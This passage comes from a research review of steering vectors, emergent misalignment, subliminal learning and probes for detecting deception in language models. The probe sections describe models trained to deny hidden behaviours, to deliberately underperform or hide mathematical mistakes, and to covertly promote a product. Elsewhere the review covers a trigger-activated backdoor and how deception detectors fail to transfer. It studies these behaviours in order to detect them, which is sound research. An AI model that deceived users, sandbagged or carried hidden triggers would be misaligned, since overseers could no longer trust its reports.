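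Raj also had the models write free-form answers, which another model scored from 0 to 4 for how much they showed the behavior:

| Behavior | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy both increased and decreased as intended. Steering toward refusal failed, although Arditi and colleagues had easily induced refusal with a single direction. Raj's vector came from pairs of answers rather than from harmful and harmless requests, and the limit on damage also kept it weak.

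Hallucination increased whichever direction Raj steered, probably because any disturbance makes a model more likely to get facts wrong. This casts doubt on one of Bas and Novak's most striking results, that steering raised hallucination scores by over 60 points more than prompting did. Their steered answers were often incoherent or off topic, so part of that increase may have come from general disruption to the model rather than a disposition to make things up.

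### Steering a skill

A single vector can also make a model perform a task. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) found that when a prompt contains a few worked examples, such as words followed by their opposites, the model often compresses them into one vector, which then determines how it treats the next input. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) extracted similar vectors and showed that they trigger the same task in prompts with no examples. The model's later layers still have to carry out the task that the vector selects.

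*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) built vectors for reasoning habits such as backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples. Adding or subtracting a vector made two reasoning models show that habit more or less often. These habits are dispositions, and changing how often a model backtracks does not necessarily improve its answers.

Others have trained vectors with RL to raise scores. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) froze every weight and trained only one vector per layer. This improved accuracy about as much as full fine-tuning on most combinations of model and mathematics benchmark. The vectors fell noticeably short in a few cases, including Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, where LoRA closed the gap.

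In the later study *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, full fine-tuning raised one model's average over six mathematics benchmarks from 21.5% to 28.4%, and a vector at every layer raised it to 25.8%. The vectors thus achieved 62% of the gain from full fine-tuning, and a single vector at one early layer achieved up to 46%. These shares depend on the baseline. The untrained model scored only 11.7% when it sampled tokens instead of always choosing the most likely one, and from that baseline the vectors at every layer achieved 84% of the gain.

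*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* interprets its results as evidence that the models already had the skill, on the working assumption that a vector can only amplify features the model has. The argument depends largely on that assumption, but other evidence supports the conclusion. As an earlier section described, most of the benefit of one such vector came from the answer's first word. *Label-free steering* (2026) proposes a cleaner test, which trains similar vectors without any correct answers by rewarding the model when it agrees with the majority of its own attempts. This training gives the model no outside information about the right answers, so any improvement would have to come from what it can already do.

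These results weaken the contrast between traits and skills. If a vector that makes a model more sycophantic is evidence that sycophancy has few dimensions, then a vector that makes it better at mathematics is equally good evidence about mathematics. More plausibly, both vectors bring out something the model could already do. The mathematics vectors did take more effort to find. Researchers usually get trait vectors by averaging a few hundred examples at one layer, while the mathematics vectors were trained with RL and mostly acted at every layer. In a model with 28 layers and activations of 3,584 numbers, that is 28 directions and about 100,000 trained parameters. Nobody seems to have trained trait vectors the same way, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the method.

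### Side effects between behaviors

Steering one behavior often changes others. Siu and colleagues found that steering usually had relatively small effects on reasoning and factual knowledge, but larger ones on sycophancy and on how much the models described themselves as human. Applying the vector only when the prompt resembled the target cases reduced these side effects, often with little loss of control over the target behavior. The traits that developers care about seem to overlap more with one another than with the skills tested, which would fit the idea that traits change in groups. However, multiple-choice tests of reasoning may be less sensitive than free-form tests of traits.

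Vectors for different traits also interfere when researchers combine them. Zeng and colleagues added two persona vectors at once for all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. Both traits came through in 64 pairs, one displaced the other in 67, and both weakened in 40. All 40 were among the 120 pairs in which both traits were steerable. Steerable traits may interfere because they depend on the same directions. Alternatively, the combined push may have been too strong, since each vector was added at full strength. A control that pairs a trait vector with a random vector would help distinguish these explanations.

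One behavior's influence on another can be much stronger than the reverse. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) assigned each of several behaviors a two-dimensional subspace in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Ablating one behavior's subspace often changed the model's decisions on other behaviors as much as on the target. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the subspace for requests that involve deception affected many other categories, while ablating the one for sexual content had a more local effect.

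Overlap between subspaces is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the asymmetry alone. Suppose behaviors A and B have unit directions *a* and *b*. Ablating *a* changes an activation *h* by −(a·h)a, which changes its component along *b* by

−(a·h)(a·b)

How much ablating *a* shifts B depends on how much of the activation on B's prompts lies along *a*, and on the overlap between *a* and *b*. If the overlap is 0.5, and B's prompts have a component of 10 along *a* while A's prompts have a component of 1 along *b*, then ablating *a* shifts B by 5 and ablating *b* shifts A by only 0.5. Sharma and colleagues report that behaviors whose subspaces lay closer to the model's final decision, such as whether to refuse or comply, tended to have larger effects on the others.

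However, their main results concern five categories of refusal, not five different dispositions. The subspaces they ablated also still contained the part that all the categories share, the decision to refuse. Some of the apparent interference between behaviors may therefore come from different ablations damaging the same refusal mechanism.

Raj's seven behaviors are more distinct, and steering one usually changed the others only slightly. At most depths, the probability of another behavior changed by an average of 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points, with a peak of 3.6. The cosine between two vectors weakly predicted whether a side effect would be positive or negative (a rank correlation of 0.29) but hardly predicted its size (0.04). So nearly perpendicular vectors don't guarantee that steering can change two traits independently.

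### Different vectors with the same effect

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that successfully steering a trait with a vector does not establish that the model represents the trait along that vector. In tests of five traits in two models, vectors with clearly different directions had indistinguishable effects on behavior, including vectors that differed by a large perpendicular component.

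The reason is that behavior puts few constraints on the vector. Adding a small vector *v* to the activations changes the outputs by approximately Jv, where *J* is the matrix of the outputs' sensitivities to each activation coordinate. If a researcher measures 100 outputs of a model whose activations have 3,584 dimensions, at least 3,484 independent directions *n* satisfy Jn = 0. Adding any of them to *v* leaves its effect on the measured outputs approximately unchanged. If *v* is the shortest vector with its effect, it is perpendicular to all of them, so adding an *n* three times as long as *v* gives a vector whose cosine with *v* is 0.32. The approximation breaks down for large vectors, but the experiments suggest that many different vectors still have similar effects.

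Other results agree. Braun built vectors for the same behaviors from seven kinds of prompt. The cosines between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet on average the vectors worked about equally well, though not always on the same questions. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *Activation Flow*, found a similar result for skills: nearly perpendicular vectors could each restore a skill a model was withholding.

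We can't infer how many dimensions a trait has from the number of vectors that steer it. As with the cones of refusal directions, many different vectors may all work through one shared component. A trait that one vector can induce may also have other dimensions. For most of the traits above, researchers have shown only that they can induce more of the behavior. They haven't ablated the direction to find out whether the model needs it to show the trait unprompted.

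## What narrow training does to broad behavior

Fine-tuning is another way to test whether traits share directions. If they do, training a model on one narrow behavior should also change behaviors that don't appear in the training data.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. This was the first reported case of emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's group found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. When the group presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared.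 The spread therefore seems to depend on what the code implies about its author, as the persona selection model would predict.

A single misalignment rate can't show how many dimensions a change in behavior has, because it reduces the change to one number before anyone looks inside the model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehavior across eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in how often they showed each kind.

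### A shared direction and its limits

Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for a common direction behind emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B. They fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice, then subtracted its mean activations on aligned answers from its mean activations on misaligned ones. When they added the resulting direction to the original chat model's activations, up to 50% of its answers were misaligned.

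They also tested whether such a direction transfers between fine-tuned models. They took one from a medical model with only nine rank-one adapters and ablated it in a model that had learned to give reckless advice about extreme sports through 336 adapters of higher rank. Misalignment fell from 20.2% to 4.5%. This is good evidence that the two models had something in common, since their data and adapters differed.

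A single rank-one adapter was also enough to cause emergent misalignment. Such an adapter pushes activations along one fixed vector, and that vector had a cosine of only 0.04 with the shared direction. This is barely above chance, since random vectors in this model's 5,120-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.014.

Only 0.16% of the adapter vector's squared length lies along the shared direction (a cosine of 0.04), yet removing that part reduced misalignment by 30%. Ablating the shared direction from the activations at the same layer reduced it by 76%. The changes that the two vectors caused in later layers had a cosine of 0.42, which suggests that the adapter's vector works largely by a different route that converges later.

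Other experiments suggest that the direction is shared mainly among similar datasets. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared directions from models trained on different kinds of data. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for bad medical advice and insecure code. The format was partly responsible, since in a Qwen model, the same medical advice rewritten as code gave a direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.46 to the original. In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, ablating the insecure-code direction raised misalignment, while ablating the model's own direction lowered it.

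In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt reached a similar conclusion for Qwen2.5-32B. They whitened the activations, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction so that a few highly variable directions couldn't dominate the comparison. Whitening reduced the cosine between the directions for financial and extreme-sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04. Among the six pairs of datasets, insecure code and medical advice had the highest whitened cosine, 0.27, and the other five pairs were between 0.03 and 0.12. Repeated runs on the insecure code gave directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise in the estimates can't explain the low values. Emergent misalignment appears to involve several partly overlapping directions.

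The models may be more alike in where misalignment arises than in its direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced which attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, contribute most to misalignment. Three of the five most influential locations were the same in every fine-tuned model.

### Why the misbehavior spreads

Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in 2026 that models learn broad misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment. A model could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, but broad misalignment reaches a lower loss on the training data and is more stable. The researchers were able to train the narrow version by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions.

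*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) provides weak evidence for this. It varied the learning schedule on one narrow dataset and found no strong run that fitted the data as well while staying better aligned elsewhere. A good narrow solution could still exist that none of those schedules would reach.

A model can become misaligned everywhere by shifting its activations in the same way on every input, but to become misaligned only about medicine, it also has to learn when to be misaligned. The broad solution may be easier because it doesn't require this condition. If so, we can infer little from its low dimension about how many dimensions a selective disposition would need.

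### Low-rank adapters against full fine-tuning

In their main experiment, Drake and Eberstadt tested whether this easier solution depends on the training method. They fine-tuned the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code, once with rank-32 LoRA and once with every weight trainable. Over four runs of each kind, the LoRA models gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time and the fully fine-tuned models 0.3%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero.

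The effect is small, and one of the four LoRA runs showed no broad misalignment. But a difference in training software or learning rate doesn't explain the effect, since the rates were 3.5% and 0.12% with both matched.

As an earlier section mentioned, misalignment fell as adapter rank rose, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. This may be partly because models with higher-rank adapters more often answered ordinary questions in code, but the rate also fell among coherent prose answers, from 15.8% to 3.1%. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, so the pattern may be specific to the larger model.

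Rank may not be the only cause. Every rank-64 adapter reached a lower training loss than every rank-1 adapter, so the rank-64 adapters had also learned more of the task. That difference can't explain the result for full fine-tuning, which ended with a higher training loss than LoRA and still produced almost no misalignment. The size of the weight change doesn't explain it either, because misalignment never rose much above 1% when Drake and Eberstadt penalized large changes during full fine-tuning.

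The kind of training data made a larger difference than the method, as these rates from a further run show:

| Training data | Rank-32 LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.75% | 0.12% |
| Good medical advice | 0.25% | 1.0% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |

In Drake and Eberstadt's explanation, an adapter with little capacity fits the insecure code by moving the activations toward the misalignment direction, because this makes the code easier to predict. When every weight is trained, the model can build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code and doesn't need to use that direction. Bad medical advice is already close to general misalignment, so learning it produces broad misbehavior under either method.

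Their measurements partly support this. Before training, the loss on insecure code fell with a slope of −0.52 as they moved activations toward the misalignment direction, compared with about zero for a random direction. After full fine-tuning, the slope was almost zero. But the slope before training was also −0.37 for secure code, so most of the initial advantage was unrelated to security flaws. In the fully fine-tuned models, ranking four datasets by the size of the slope matched their ranking by how much misalignment they caused, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

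The medical result also shows how much the senses of dimension can differ. The change was spread over many directions in the weights, but about half of its effect on behavior depended on one direction in the activations. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the strongest directions of the fully fine-tuned medical model's weight change, misalignment returned gradually as they kept more, up to the 256 they tested. Ablating a single direction from the activations cut misalignment from 21% to 10%.

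### Transplanting the direction

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether a direction extracted from a misaligned model also causes misalignment in other models. They took directions from models fine-tuned on insecure code and added them to models that shared only their pretraining. For example, they moved a direction from a fine-tuned chat model into the original base model. The recipients gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. On 20 new questions, the base model gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time with the extracted direction and 3.4% with random ones.

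So the direction has a modest effect of its own, but in the original chat model it produced no misaligned answers out of 800. A different vector, which the researchers built by instructing the chat model to behave badly or well, made 11.5% of that model's answers misaligned. But ablating this second vector in the medical model didn't reduce misalignment. The misaligned model didn't depend on the vector that best induced the behavior, so that vector failed half of the test for steering dimensionality.

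### Steering during training

Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned models on bad medical advice while pushing them away from a single misalignment direction throughout training. Misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter model. Pushing along random directions didn't raise it. If misalignment depended on that one direction, pushing the models away from it should have prevented the problem.

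The most likely reason is that the model learned to compensate. Suppose the medical data is easiest to fit when activations have a component of 5 along the misalignment direction. Ordinary training teaches the model to produce 5. If the researchers subtract 4 throughout training, the model has to produce 9 to end up with 5, and once they stop subtracting, the full 9 remains. The result is evidence that the direction matters for misalignment, even though subtracting it during training made things worse.

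Ablation during training has worked better. Producing more of a component that ablation removes does not reduce the training loss. When Drake and Eberstadt ablated the misalignment direction while training LoRA adapters on insecure code, 2.0% of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they ablated a random direction. They conclude that removing a direction helps when it is a shortcut, as with insecure code, and backfires when it is part of a more distributed solution, as with medical advice. But the insecure-code experiment used ablation with LoRA, while the medical-advice experiment used subtraction with full fine-tuning, and the subtraction alone could account for the reversal.

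Nadaf also used ablation, on a small subspace found before any harmful training. To find it, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful, then took the main differences in activations. These differences were similar across four subjects, including code and medicine. Ablating the subspace throughout a later fine-tuning run reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while ablating a random subspace of the same size had no effect.

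However, this also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data. The subspace may therefore represent bad advice in general rather than a separable tendency for it to spread. The experiment shows that the model needed the subspace to become misaligned, but it doesn't show that one can remove the broad effect and keep the narrow one.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through apparently unrelated data. They told a "teacher" model that it loved an animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the original model, on the rest. The student then named the same animal as its favorite. Resolution presents both subliminal learning and emergent misalignment as consequences of the correlations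 models learn between traits in pretraining.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations by a roughly constant vector, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. Learning to predict those numbers gives the student a similar shift, which also makes it prefer cats. This explains why the preference usually doesn't transfer when teacher and student are different models, because the vector that means "cat" in one affects the numbers differently in another.

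When they ablated the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they removed the instruction and steered the teacher with the vector instead, the preference transferred. Undoing the student's learned shift along one direction removed over half of the effect. Across 16 animals, the preferences that steering could induce were mostly the ones that transferred (correlation 0.75). *Subliminal Steering* (2026) similarly found that the student's activations shift along the teacher's steering vector, at the layers where the researchers had applied it.

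One vector captures only part of what the instruction does. Adding it to the original model improved predictions of the teacher's numbers only about a third as much as the instruction did. Blank and colleagues also say that their vector doesn't fully account for the preference in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Does low-rank training create the low-dimensional result?

Blank and colleagues mostly used rank-8 adapters, and in three models they found no subliminal learning with full fine-tuning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the same and concluded that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. If they are right, the low dimension may come from the training method rather than the trait.

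A limit on rank could produce such a result partly by construction. A rank-one adapter on an output matrix can push that layer's activations only along one line, so finding one important direction in a model trained this way isn't very informative. The limit also affects which solution training finds. Suppose either one general change in character or 30 separate changes, each for a different kind of example, would fit the data. Full fine-tuning could find either, but a rank-one adapter can make only the general change. Someone who studied only the adapter would find a one-dimensional trait, although full fine-tuning might have produced something quite different.

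*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* supports the second point but argues that the effect does not require LoRA. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers, Qwen2.5-7B named cats as its favorite animal 87% of the time with a rank-one adapter and 3% of the time with full fine-tuning. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. These figures use the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer in each case, so they show each method's best result rather than its typical one.

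Other ways of favoring simple solutions had the same effect as low rank. With 10,000 lists, a rank-256 adapter barely acquired the preference, but with a penalty on large weights, it acquired the preference about as strongly as a rank-8 adapter. Adding new lists may work for a similar reason. A model can memorize a short dataset, but each new list makes memorizing harder, while the teacher's bias stays the same. Repeating the same 10,000 lists up to 40 times did not have the same effect as adding new ones.

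*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) offers a complementary explanation, in which the student has to recover the teacher's vector from very noisy evidence. Results from another model also suggest that high ranks don't prevent subliminal learning when there is enough data. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students trained on 100,000 lists typically became about 48 times as likely to give the teacher's preferred answer at rank 8, and about 31 times as likely at rank 256.

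So a trait can spread without low-rank training, but low-rank training can make it spread from data that would otherwise have little effect. The weight changes in the successful full fine-tuning runs didn't seem to be low-rank, though the students' activations could have shifted mostly along one direction. Blank and colleagues found weaker but noticeable alignment with the teacher's vector when they fully fine-tuned students on the outputs of steered teachers.

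Regularization, which favors simple solutions, doesn't always make behavior spread. Soligo, Turner and colleagues kept misalignment narrow with a penalty that is also a form of regularization. Their penalty directly discourages changes in what the model says, which is probably why it had the opposite effect from a penalty on the weights. A weight penalty only discourages large changes to the weights, and one small change can affect every answer.

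### Facts can spread along one direction too

Knowledge can spread this way too. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, one task gave Gemma 3 12B the distances and compass directions between "City 12345" and various real cities, then asked it factual questions about the unnamed city. Another showed it inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and asked it to describe the function. Adding a constant vector wherever the code name appeared worked at least as well as LoRA. So one vector can produce broad effects for a fact, such as which city a code name stands for, as well as for a trait. As with traits, the vector could use what the model already knew, since it didn't have to teach the model anything about the city itself.

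The LoRA adapters in these experiments also behaved much like steering vectors. A rank-64 adapter on one layer pushed activations in almost parallel directions across the 40 tokens examined. It could have used as many as 64 directions, so the limit on rank can't explain this. Restricting training to one layer did help on the city and function tasks. Adapters on all layers at once almost completely failed the final questions, while an adapter on a single well-chosen layer did much better, probably because it overfitted less.

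### Behavior that depends on a condition

As an earlier section described, a constant vector was enough to create a backdoor that made Gemma choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe ones otherwise. Such conditional behavior should be harder to produce with a constant vector, but the vector seems to work by changing what the last token attends to, so that the model picks up the trigger whenever it is present. When the researchers restored the original attention queries, the backdoor stopped working.

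LoRA and the vector both failed the final test, which asked the model whether it had a backdoor. The experiment therefore shows only that neither method taught the model to report the condition, not that conditional behavior needs more than one vector.

Subliminal learning better illustrates what a constant vector misses. Nief and colleagues found that a student's preference often depended on seeing the same opening instructions as in training. One student named wolves 50% of the time when those instructions identified it as Qwen, but only 13% without them, compared with 9% before training. Switching the adapters off only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. The student had learned both a preference and a condition for showing it, and adding the same vector to every prompt could reproduce only the preference.

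Emergent misalignment also varies with context. Li and colleagues found that models misbehaved more on prompts whose activations before fine-tuning were closer to those of the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehavior. Prompting a model to act as an evil character produced no such trend, so they conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a change of persona. But fine-tuning could also have taught the model to adopt a persona more readily in some contexts than in others, so the result is stronger evidence against a constant shift in character than against personas.

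The closest comparison between a trait and a skill comes from a much smaller network. Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can learn to recognize handwritten digits by imitating three teacher outputs that have no assigned meaning. Blank and colleagues repeated this but trained only the student's bias terms, which add a constant vector at each layer. The student's accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing, although full training brought it above 50%. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* found that the digit skill transferred best at ranks 8 to 64, whereas the preference for cats transferred best at rank one. This fits the hypothesis, but the small network had to learn the skill without any pretraining, while Qwen had already learned about cats in pretraining and needed only a change in preference.

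## Probing for honesty, bias and skills

Researchers use linear probes to look for a trait or a skill in a model's activations without changing the model. They often score a probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one. They have to test the probe on new examples, because a probe with 4,096 weights and a threshold can usually fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 4,097 examples.

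Even perfect success on new examples doesn't show that the model uses the information, as Galeone and colleagues found with invented entities. It is also weak evidence about dimension. Suppose a model stores whether a statement is true in 50 different coordinates, each with its own noise. The best probe takes a weighted sum of all 50, which is a single direction. A probe with one output will therefore find "one direction" for anything it can detect.

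*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a probe's direction can be almost perpendicular to the direction along which the model stores the property, unless the lengths of the vectors involved are limited.

### Truth, belief and intent to deceive

A probe for honesty might detect whether a statement is true, whether the model believes it, or whether the model is trying to mislead someone. A model that misremembers a date says something false but believes it. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a knowing falsehood as a statement the model believes to be false, even if it happens to be true. A statement the model believes doesn't count, even if it is meant to mislead.

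Intent is harder to establish. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. Their examples include a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice, which may be carrying out a trained response without aiming to make Alice believe anything. A model told to play a liar may only be following instructions. To distinguish such behavior from strategic deception, one has to vary the situation and see whether the behavior depends on what the listener believes.

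A probe on one model can detect deception by another. In *AgentDecept* (2026), GLM-4.7-Flash read transcripts of Gemini working as an agent, and a probe on GLM's activations detected falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. Since GLM hadn't written the transcripts, the probe must have detected something GLM picked up from the text, rather than Gemini's intent itself. Despite the high AUROC, the probe is less useful in practice when false alarms must be rare. With a threshold that gave false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the falsified transcripts, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%.

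### Truth directions and negation

Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models separate true from false statements along a line in activation space. Others soon found that such probes could fail on negated sentences. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues explained these failures with a two-dimensional truth subspace.

To see how a second dimension causes the failure, let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for an ordinary sentence and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activation contains

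t·g + t·p·q

where *g* and *q* are perpendicular vectors. On ordinary sentences, *p* is always 1, so a probe trained on them will point along g + q. On negated sentences the activation contains t(g − q), and the probe computes t(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²). If *g* and *q* are equally long, that is zero, and if *q* is longer, the probe gets every answer backwards. Training on both kinds of sentence averages out *q* and leaves *g*, which works for both. So truth varies along two dimensions here, but reading it still takes only one.

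Negation is one of several difficulties. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found a consistent truth direction in only some models, mostly the more capable ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions differ a lot between layers and emerge in later layers for reasoning than for facts. Even a simple instruction to judge whether a statement is correct changed the geometry of these directions.

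In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested transfer most systematically. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but AUROC fell to about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In one, the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements counted as lies because they went against what the user expected.

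The second result may not be a failure, because the dataset's labels are reversed and a perfect detector of literal truth would score zero on it. Smith and colleagues also consider it unclear whether a model is being dishonest in cases like this, where it plays a liar but says something true. The failure on sycophantic lies is more informative, since the model had given a different answer when nobody pressed it.

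A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a general direction exists, even though a probe trained on one kind of truth may not find it. But the model may not use that direction. Ying and colleagues found that steering Llama-3.1-8B along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of a correct answer over an incorrect one by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Both effects are small, so this is weak evidence.

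### Different kinds of lie

Probes for deception transfer less well than probes for simple truth. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to tell whether a simple factual statement followed an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be dishonest, then tested them on ten deception datasets. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) ran a similar test on four datasets with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on other scenarios. The table gives AUROC for probes trained on other data and for probes trained on the test scenario.

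| Study | Test | Trained elsewhere | Trained on the same scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | Ten datasets | 0.689 | At least 0.993 on nine |
| Moustafa and colleagues | Four datasets | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Yoo and Skapars | Hiding insider trading | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Yoo and Skapars | Underperforming on purpose | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The right-hand column may exaggerate how well the activations represent deception, because a probe trained within one dataset can also exploit that dataset's quirks. Still, the activations usually contained information about deception, and the transferred probes used the wrong direction to read it.

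In one dataset that Moustafa and colleagues used, models denied knowing how to do something hazardous. The transferred probe scored about 0.14 on it, far worse than chance. Reversing the probe's answers would have given 0.86, so its direction was informative but had the wrong sign. A two-dimensional probe based on Bürger's subspace did no better than the ordinary one on average (0.48), so handling negation wasn't enough.

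In experiments by Natarajan and colleagues, the wording of the training instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in probe performance. The best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because they chose each probe after seeing its score on that dataset. Still, some of the gains made sense because the instructions matched the dataset. For example, instructions about lying under pressure raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697 on a dataset where models lied under pressure.

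Yoo and Skapars looked for a smaller space in which probes would transfer. They took the 100 principal components along which the role-play activations varied most, and selected those that most improved a role-play-trained probe's performance on the new scenario. On average, 8 to 15 components were enough to raise AUROC to 0.929 for insider trading and 0.832 for deliberate underperformance. The final probe was still a single direction built from those components, so their number is not a count of the dimensions of deception. Choosing them required labeled examples from the new scenario. When a language model chose components from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, it recovered 78% of the improvement on insider trading but only 25% on underperformance.

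### Models trained to lie

Most of these lies came from prompts that told or encouraged a model to lie. Lies that a model learned in training could look different internally. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute fine-tuned 13 models to have a hidden behavior and deny it. One model knew the user's gender but said it didn't. The models' written reasoning showed that they knew what they were denying.

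Three detectors that use activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed that they were lying. Cooney and colleagues also corrected a well-known 2025 result, in which a probe was reported to catch at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false alarm rate. After they fixed how its threshold was set, the probe caught 73.2%.

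Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of the same kinds of model and one of their own. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In most of these, the lie contradicted something stated earlier in the text. The probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on two that hid the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that hid its deliberate mistakes in mathematics.

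The two sets of results aren't directly comparable. A badly set threshold can lower balanced accuracy but doesn't affect AUROC. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only the lies that a monitor could recognize from the model's reasoning. But the improvement suggests that the narrow training data caused much of the earlier problem.

Their best probes were small neural networks that read many tokens and several layers. When models changed an answer because of a hint, the networks that read many tokens beat both a linear probe and a nonlinear probe that read only one token. Reading more of the text seems to have helped more than nonlinearity did, so the networks' success may not mean that deception is nonlinear. On political falsehoods from Chinese models, all four kinds of probe scored at least 0.98, except on the smallest model.

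A simpler method did as well as the probe on the eight trained liars. After the model's denial, one can ask it whether it answered truthfully and compare the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No". The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe, so the model's outputs evidently contained much of the information the probe used.

One of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud provider to business customers and denied doing so, but behaved normally toward free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of its denials to free users. The model's activations for the same words differed depending on which character it was playing. A direction that detects lies therefore has to track what the model represents as true, which can change with the context.

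### Is sycophancy one disposition?

Sycophancy covers at least two behaviors, agreeing with a user who is wrong and praising the user too much. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared both with genuine agreement, in which the user is right. In Qwen3-30B, the direction for excessive praise was nearly perpendicular to those for both kinds of agreement at every layer. The directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement started out almost identical (cosine 0.99) but were nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (cosine 0.07).

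This could happen without any separate mechanism for sycophantic agreement. Suppose a model has one coordinate for whether it agrees (+1 or −1) and another for whether the user's claim is true (+1 or −1). Sycophantic agreement is at (1, −1). If the four combinations are equally common, the other three average (−⅓, ⅓), so the difference between sycophantic agreement and that average points along (1, −1). The same calculation for genuine agreement, at (1, 1), gives a direction along (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the first. In early layers, before the model has computed whether the claim is true, only the agreement coordinate exists, so the two directions coincide, as they do in the data.

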